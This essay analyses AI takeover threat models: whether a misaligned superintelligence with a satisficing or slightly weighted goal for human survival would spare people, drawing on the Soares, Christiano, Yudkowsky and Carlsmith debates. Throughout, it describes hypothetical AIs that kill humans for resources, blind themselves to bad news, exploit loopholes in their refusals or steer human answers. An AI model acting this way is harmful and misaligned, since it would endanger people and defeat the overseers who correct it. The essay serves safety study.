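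Another commenter objected that the agent should value any number of paperclips above nine the same as nine, so that it would gain nothing by changing. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer whose score has an upper limit. In the survival case, this is the agent that keeps building defenses.

The discussion of Armstrong's post includes several suggestions about what an agent would do once it reached its target. It might stop, but any machines it had built for the purpose could keep running. If it also had to keep its estimate above the threshold in the future, it could blind itself so that no bad news could lower the estimate. An AI that had to stay 99% sure that people were safe might stop checking on them. One more hopeful commenter thought that a satisficer might make only modest demands, since trying to take over the world would provoke resistance. This argument works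 only if the agent is weak enough for people to resist it effectively.

The basic difficulty is that many plans pass the threshold and the goal doesn't rank them, so the choice depends on a tie-breaking rule. A good rule could make the AI quite safe. Suppose the AI considers plans that people might have carried out anyway, and 999 in 1,000 of them pass. If it picks at random among those, weighted by how likely people were to choose each one, no plan becomes more than about 0.1% more likely than before. A quantilizer that instead ranks the same plans by the exact probability that humanity survives and picks from the top 1% could make an extreme plan 100 times more likely.

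An AI with that tie-breaking rule would be useful for vetoing dangerous plans, but it wouldn't devise a defense against a new disease or a hostile AI if people were unlikely to think of one themselves. If the world became so dangerous that only one ordinary plan in 100 passed, the rule could also make a passing plan up to 100 times more likely. So a survival threshold puts very little pressure on the world while humans are fairly safe, and much more when they are in danger.

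### How many mistakes a yes-or-no goal can absorb

The best formal argument for a narrow goal comes from the finite model in which Cross and colleagues counted how many states an AI could misjudge. Their theorem about perfect states covers goals with at least three levels of value, but survival has only two, so the argument needs a small adjustment. Suppose that humans assign 1 to the S states in which they survive and 0 to every other state. The AI's values also lie between 0 and 1.

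An AI's values are catastrophic in the strict sense only if every optimizer ends in the worst outcome, which here is extinction. If the AI correctly assigns 1 to even one survival state, nothing can score higher, so at least one optimizer would choose that state. Catastrophic values must therefore be wrong about all S survival states. They must also overrate at least one extinction state, because if all the extinction states correctly scored 0, no survival state could score lower, and some optimizer could still choose survival. Catastrophic values therefore require at least S + 1 mistakes.

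Suppose a world has 1,000 states and humans survive in 400 of them. The AI would have to misjudge at least 401 states to be catastrophic, so a guarantee that it misjudges no more than 40% of them would rule out catastrophe. If people instead graded the same states in detail and considered none of them perfect, a single mistake could be catastrophic, and the guarantee would have to be 400 times stricter.

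This protection comes from the number of states that count as perfect, not from the shortness of the goal. A list of 100 modest requirements, such as enough food, some privacy and occasional music, would tolerate just as many mistakes if 400 states met all of them. A very short goal, such as having the greatest possible number of people alive, might have only one perfect state and so tolerate almost no mistakes. The theorem supports goals that are easy to satisfy, and survival is one that also happens to be short.

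One mistake can still be fatal, because the theorem excludes only values that fail under every optimizer. Suppose the AI classifies 999 states correctly but counts a freezer of embryos as survival. The freezer then ties with the 400 states in which humans really survive. If the AI broke ties by using the fewest resources, it would choose the freezer every time.

The count also ignores the size of the mistakes. If the AI scores every survival state at 0.999 instead of 1, and one extinction state at 1, it has made 401 mistakes. 400 of them are trivial, but its values are still catastrophic because it ranks the extinction state highest. If training produces small errors everywhere, as it usually does, the requirement to get all the survival states wrong is easy to meet. The requirement offers real protection only if the AI also judges states with a plain yes or no, or treats anything above some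 score as good enough.

Survival may also be rare among the states that a powerful AI could bring about. Critch and Krueger call their argument for this the Human Fragility Argument. Machines can already operate under the sea, in space and on Mars, where people would die without protection. Most of the ways a powerful technology could transform the Earth would therefore leave it unlivable for people. Critch and Krueger compare the likely result of an arbitrary AI to the conditions on an arbitrary planet.

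A second example shows how this weakens the guarantee. Suppose that humans survive in 1,000 of a world's million possible states. An AI judges all 1,000 correctly, but wrongly counts 1% of the other states as survival. It classifies about 99% of all states correctly. But humans survive in only 1,000 of the 10,990 states it counts as survival, so a Boltzmann optimizer that started with every state equally likely would leave humans alive only about 9% of the time. Most positive results from a fairly accurate test for a rare disease are false alarms for the same reason.

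The comparison with an arbitrary planet is less worrying for an AI that someone has actually aimed at human survival, because the AI starts in a world where people are already alive, and many of the easiest plans leave them alive. Critch and Krueger say that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into making a system safe, and they don't try to estimate how much would be enough. Their argument is strongest for a goal unrelated to humans, but for a survival goal it mainly shows how harmful it would be if the AI misunderstood what survival means.

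### How much information a smaller goal saves

The information bound from Marklund and colleagues gives a less encouraging estimate. Consider their simple case again, with a safe result required at least half the time, but suppose that only one outcome in a million is attainable, so the goal has to account for a million alternatives. Suppose also that one outcome in 1,000 is good by the standard of all human values and one in 10 leaves humans alive. These shares are invented for illustration.

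For the full standard, finding a good outcome takes about 4.0 bits per alternative, so with a million alternatives the goal needs at least 4.0 million bits, or about 500 kilobytes. For survival, it takes about 0.74 bits per alternative, so the minimum is 0.74 million bits, or about 92 kilobytes. Acceptable outcomes are 100 times more common under the survival standard, but the minimum is only about five times smaller, because the bits needed per alternative depend on the logarithm of how rare acceptable outcomes are, and there are still a million alternatives.

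A 50% chance of survival would also satisfy almost nobody. People might accept a future that is good by all their values half the time, if the other half were merely disappointing, but they would want much better odds against extinction. If the designer asks for survival 99% of the time, the minimum rises to about 3.2 million bits. This is nearly as much as the more ambitious goal needed at 50%, though that goal would need 9.8 million bits at 99%.

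A designer could save many more bits through the number of alternatives. The goal "people are alive", like keeping the power on through a storm, covers a very wide range of outcomes, and an AI could probably bring about one of them in almost any circumstances. In the version of the model with grouped outcomes, if the easiest group to reach were attainable half the time, the minimum for a 50% chance of survival would fall from 0.74 million bits to about 1.5 bits.

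That reduction would be enormous, but it depends on the AI already having the right groups. An AI that grouped living people with frozen embryos or sedated bodies would need more information to separate them. "People are living well" also covers countless outcomes, and it could allow nearly as large a reduction if the AI had learned that concept correctly. On these assumptions, asking for survival instead of a good future gives a reduction by a factor of about five, while asking for a concept the AI has already learned gives a reduction by a factor of several hundred thousand.

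## Human survival as a small part of a larger goal

An AI could also have a goal that is mostly about other things and gives only a little weight to human survival. Nearly all of its optimization would then serve those other things. How much people got would depend at least as much on the form of the goal as on the weight given to their survival.

Suppose an AI divides a budget of 1 between humans, who get x, and paperclips, which get 1 − x. Humans have weight w in its goal and paperclips have weight 1 − w. If both terms are linear, so that each unit is worth as much as the last, the score is

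(1 − w)(1 − x) + wx = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x.

When w is below one half, 2w − 1 is negative, so every unit that goes to humans lowers the score. The AI therefore gives humans nothing, whether it puts 49% of the weight on them or none.

With logarithmic terms, the score is

(1 − w) log(1 − x) + w log x.

Giving humans a slightly larger share now raises the goal's human term by w/x per unit and lowers its paperclip term by (1 − w)/(1 − x). These rates are equal at x = w, so humans get a share equal to their weight, however small it is. Because log x falls without limit as x approaches zero, the AI would give up any number of paperclips to avoid leaving people with nothing. This goal ranks outcomes exactly as the product x^w(1 − x)^(1−w) does, so the earlier contrast between values that add and values that multiply also applies within the AI's own goal.

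Only the human term needs this shape. If the human term is logarithmic and the paperclip term is linear, humans get a share of w/(1 − w), which is close to w when w is small. If the human term is linear and the paperclip term is logarithmic, humans get nothing at any weight below one half. An AI can therefore want unlimited paperclips and still leave people their share, as long as it values the first resources people receive far more than later ones.

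### What it would cost to spare the Earth

A very small share might be enough. The Earth has a radius R of 6,371 kilometers and orbits at a distance d of 149.6 million kilometers. By the time sunlight reaches us it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and the Earth blocks a disk of area πR². It therefore intercepts

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's output, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

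Survival may not fit either of the two forms above, since humanity either survives or doesn't. Suppose the AI assigns a value of w to human survival and zero to extinction, and still values paperclips linearly. Leaving the Earth its sunlight lowers the value the AI gets from paperclips by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × (1 − w), so the AI leaves it whenever w is above about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The table compares the three forms, assuming the AI's total resources are the Sun's output.

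| Weight on humans | Both terms linear | Both terms logarithmic | Yes-or-no survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | nothing | 40% of the Sun's output | Earth's sunlight |
| 1 in a million | nothing | 2,200 times Earth's sunlight | Earth's sunlight |
| 1 in a billion | nothing | 2.2 times Earth's sunlight | Earth's sunlight |
| 1 in a trillion | nothing | 0.2% of Earth's sunlight | nothing |

The last column assumes that people can survive only on a sunlit Earth, but keeping people alive could take far less energy than that. A trillionth of the Sun's output would leave the Earth frozen, but it is about 48 kilowatts per person alive today, roughly 20 times the energy people now use. In principle, that could grow food under lamps for everyone. So an AI that cared slightly about bare survival, and could easily spare the Earth, would still prefer the sealed shelters, this time because they use fewer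 resources rather than because they are safe.

An AI may want the Sun's mass as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* says that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that a computer's maximum possible speed is proportional to its energy, most of which is in its mass. An AI that wanted to compute as much as possible might therefore take the Sun apart. To leave the Sun intact, it would have to give up nearly all the mass in the solar system.

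The AI could take the Sun and light the Earth with a fusion lamp instead. If the lamp ran as efficiently as the Sun, it would need about 280 kilograms of hydrogen a second, or about four trillionths of the Sun's mass over a billion years. That is still very little hydrogen, but the AI would have to build the lamp and keep it running, because people would die if it took the Sun and then left them alone.

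How much an AI would lose by sparing humanity also depends on what else it expects to own. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so giving up the whole Sun would be a negligible loss to an AI that is content to wait for the others, but an enormous one if the AI mostly cares about what it can do this century.

### Whether an AI would pay

*But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) by Soares considers an AI that is indifferent to people. In the budget model, its weight on humans is zero, so any gain from killing them is enough reason to do it, however small. Soares argues that the AI could mine asteroids and still kill us, in response to the common suggestion that it would ignore us and mine asteroids instead. If plants, animals and people contain more energy than it takes to collect them, the AI can harvest them as well as the asteroids and the Sun. If it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors,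 the Earth freezes, which would kill people without the AI touching them. The AI could also gain from killing people because, having just built one superintelligence, they might build another that could rival it.

Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply once people had cars. The remaining horses survive because some people like them. An AI would spare humans too if it liked having them around more than it liked whatever it could make from their atoms. But Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem.

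The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment that Soares should have put a number on the gain. Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of this gain would come from industrializing faster. An AI that industrialized as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill a lot of people incidentally, and Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year.

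A rough calculation puts the loss from a month's delay well within Christiano's range. The part of the universe that a spacecraft could ever reach has a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years, which shrinks by about one light-year per year because space is expanding. A year's delay therefore loses about one part in 5.5 billion of the volume, and a month's delay about one part in 66 billion. The energy in living things adds very little. Soares recalled, without rechecking, that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area, so burning all of it would yield about as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in ten days.

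Christiano also thought that a powerful AI could guard against human rivals for much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with the amount in that person's food.

When human survival requires so few resources, even a very slight preference for or against it outweighs them, so Christiano thought the argument should be about whether an AI would have such a preference. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving nature, treating fictional characters well and honoring gods they doubt exist. This case corresponds to the yes-or-no column of the table, where a weight of one in a billion is enough.

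Yudkowsky replied to the general idea in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and he compared this to the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's wealth. Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time, so the fraction came to $77. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would never miss it. You could offer him a cookie in exchange, but he would have to want it at that price and be unable to get one more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks humans hoping to trade with a superintelligence would be in the same position.

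The comparison shows that an agent won't necessarily give something away just because it can easily spare it. It is a much weaker objection to Christiano, who was arguing about how much an AI would care about human survival as well as how little it would lose by sparing humans. Arnault does give money away. In 2019 his family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame, over two million times what the stranger wants. Very rich agents evidently do spend small fractions of their wealth on things that bring them little in return. But you couldn't have predicted from Arnault's wealth that he would give to a cathedral rather than to the stranger.

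Christiano argued that the weight would probably not be zero, mostly in another exchange with Soares in 2023. He defined kindness narrowly, as respecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist, and estimated that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on it. He argued that humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have seen, so it would be surprising if AIs were a million times less kind. He also argued that minds have many separate preferences, and each is another chance for a little kindness to appear. Selection hardly acts against amounts this small, and developers train AI systems to imitate kind people and to be kind to users.

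Yudkowsky had answered that human kindness depended on about ten particular accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favors and their habit of understanding others through empathy. Christiano thought such a list supported the opposite conclusion, because if ten separate things each made humans somewhat kinder, a different mind would probably have other things that did the same. He found one opposing argument compelling, which was that evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid and stopped before it could remove their excess kindness, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become smarter. But he thought this would matter only if kindness was a disadvantage in training.

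Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mainly because an AI might have to give up more to spare them under some conditions. If several AIs are fighting, a few days' head start may be worth a large share of all resources instead of a billionth, so an AI that gives human survival a weight of one in a million would no longer spare anyone. A weak AI might also have to kill or threaten people to win, and an AI might dislike humans or want the Earth in particular for a data center. Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI would quickly gain a decisive lead. Other participants' estimates differed widely. One first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after taking over, and later lowered it to about 20%.

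### What a slight concern would buy

Soares accepted that an AI might well care a little about something like humans. He objected that the AI would then build an improved imitation of humanity, which he didn't count as sparing us. People who set out to preserve nature might likewise end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

The budget model makes this objection more precise. A logarithmic term stops the AI from spending the human share on paperclips, but the AI can still spend it on something other than people. Suppose the AI counts some artificial creature as human, and the creature needs half as many resources to keep. The AI will spend the entire share on the creatures, because it trades them off against people linearly and so favors whichever needs fewer resources. The edge cases of what counts as "human" and "surviving" therefore matter just as much when survival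 is a minor goal.

The model also treats concern for humans as separate from the AI's other preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it would stay separate, arguing on the If Anyone Builds It website that an AI's other preferences would distort any one small preference. For example, an AI might slightly want people to exist and strongly want text to be predictable. People who only said predictable things would satisfy both preferences, so the AI would prefer them to the people we have.

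Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a related argument to Christiano. He expected an AI that cared about humans to arrive at an ideal version of a human that it considered more worthy of care than any existing person. For a language model, he speculated, this might be a mind better suited than ours to producing internet text. He thought that concepts such as "existing", "weak" and "preference" would stop having a clear meaning as an AI examined them and optimized for them. He expected that he too would, after enough reflection, stop giving special consideration to beings who happened to be alive in 2022.

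Christiano replied that he didn't believe humans would give up 99% of their kindness toward existing beings if they had enough time to reflect. In the comment that Habryka was answering, he had distinguished this kindness from a taste for objects of a certain kind, arguing that we don't just enjoy the look of cows but also care a little that actual cows get what they want. Similarly, if you love your mother, a stranger who is wittier and cheaper to feed can't replace her, because your love is for her in particular. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that AIs might learn a general respect for the boundaries of others. Such an AI would leave existing humans alone, even though it would have no reason to create humans if there were none.

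Soares thought this moved the difficulty to the phrase "what they want". An AI might use a small amount of resources to grant every wish people made, and only the most careful people would survive their own wishes. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences included letting the baby grow up. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilization, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted.

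Christiano answered that this standard was too high, because you can avoid doing something people consider as bad as death without a complete theory of their interests. They can tell you they don't want it, and most people who were trying to help would then stop. This seems to me the best reply to the substitution objection, because people themselves supply the missing information. It resembles the earlier case in which an agent that could ask about its actual options needed 4 bits of information about human values instead of 4,000.

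The weakness is that a strong optimizer can influence the answers. Soares worried that people might agree to each change in a series and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. He still said the exchange had moved him somewhat toward expecting an AI to warp existing humans rather than kill them.

In the *Transcript* of a question session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care about us only by "a very tiny fraction" to spare us, but says that instilling this is basically the same problem as making it care completely. He compares it to a computer that runs an old operating system nearly all the time and Windows 11 occasionally, which still requires someone to write all of Windows 11.

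The comparison is right about how complex the concern is. A goal that gives human survival a weight of one in a billion needs as long a description of what a person is, and of what counts as leaving a person in peace, as a goal that gives it a weight of one half. But the comparison assumes that somebody has to write the description. Nobody wrote one for evolution, and humans still ended up caring a little about cows. Christiano was asking how often training would produce a slight concern that nobody had specified, and the difficulty of writing one by hand doesn't answer that question.

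### Yudkowsky and Soares's book and Carlsmith's reply

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, and that the world such an AI would most want contains almost nothing of value to us. Its online *Resources for Chapter 5* gives two main answers to people who hope for some leniency: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say the book's title doesn't express complete certainty and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

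Chapter 5 argues that an AI with many complicated preferences can never be fully satisfied, because "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so the AI could always get a little more of what it wants by using more matter and energy. The budget model supports this, but it also shows that an open-ended preference doesn't by itself leave humans with nothing. If the AI values paperclips linearly and people logarithmically, it devotes some resources to people and the rest to paperclips. If it has a yes-or-no preference for human survival, it sets aside the resources that survival requires, as long as turning them into paperclips would add less value than the weight it gives survival.

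The argument also has the same structure as Christiano's. Here the claim is that an AI with many preferences probably has at least one that is insatiable, and Christiano's is that it probably has at least one that is kind. Both could easily be true of the same AI. The insatiable preference is more likely, because a preference about almost anything can be insatiable, whereas a kind one has to be about actual people and what they want.

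In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith questions whether an AI would have many preferences. It might pursue only some strange version of reward, for example. That would remove the book's reason for expecting an insatiable preference, but also Christiano's reason for expecting a kind one.

Carlsmith nevertheless accepts that value is fragile when an AI optimizes extremely hard for long-term outcomes. He allows an exception for values that put "non-trivial weight on something exactly right". Even if such an AI were wrong about nearly everything else, people would still get something good from the part that was right. The weight needed depends on the form of the goal. It could be a billionth for a yes-or-no concern, but it would have to be more than half if the right and wrong parts of the goal were both linear in resources.

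In 2024, Carlsmith imagined an AI with diminishing returns that gets 99% of its utility from few resources. Such an AI would give up even less utility by sparing people. If the remaining 1% is spread evenly over everything else, the Earth's sunlight is worth only about 4.5 trillionths of the AI's total utility, and a yes-or-no concern 100 times weaker than before would protect it. But an AI with no concern for humans would still take the sunlight once it could do so without risk.

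Carlsmith's main disagreement with the book is about which motives have to be right. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares treat taking over the world as having almost no downside for an AI, so that even a slight benefit would be enough to make it try. If the attempt could fail, or if the AI was averse to some of the necessary steps, the risk or the aversion might outweigh its ambition. Carlsmith would therefore rely less on what an AI wants from the distant future and more on what it refuses to do. For example, an agent that refuses to lie won't lie now even to prevent itself from telling five lies later.

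An AI that gives human survival a weight of one in a billion within a larger goal will sacrifice people when sparing them would lose more than a billionth of the value it could otherwise achieve, as might happen in a war between AIs. A firm refusal to kill people has no such threshold, because it removes some options before the AI compares the rest. It also needs to be right only in the situations the AI actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to image recognition systems, which classify pictures in ways that aren't quite human but are often reliable enough to use.

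Carlsmith recognizes that such an AI might look for the closest plan that its refusals don't cover. If it refused to kill anyone but didn't count dimming the Sun as killing, its refusal wouldn't stop it from dimming the Sun. An AI is more likely to find such a plan if it can search through more of them, so he thinks this approach is most promising for AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs with strange motives to reject power when they are smarter than humans, and he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm that anyone might have to try it.
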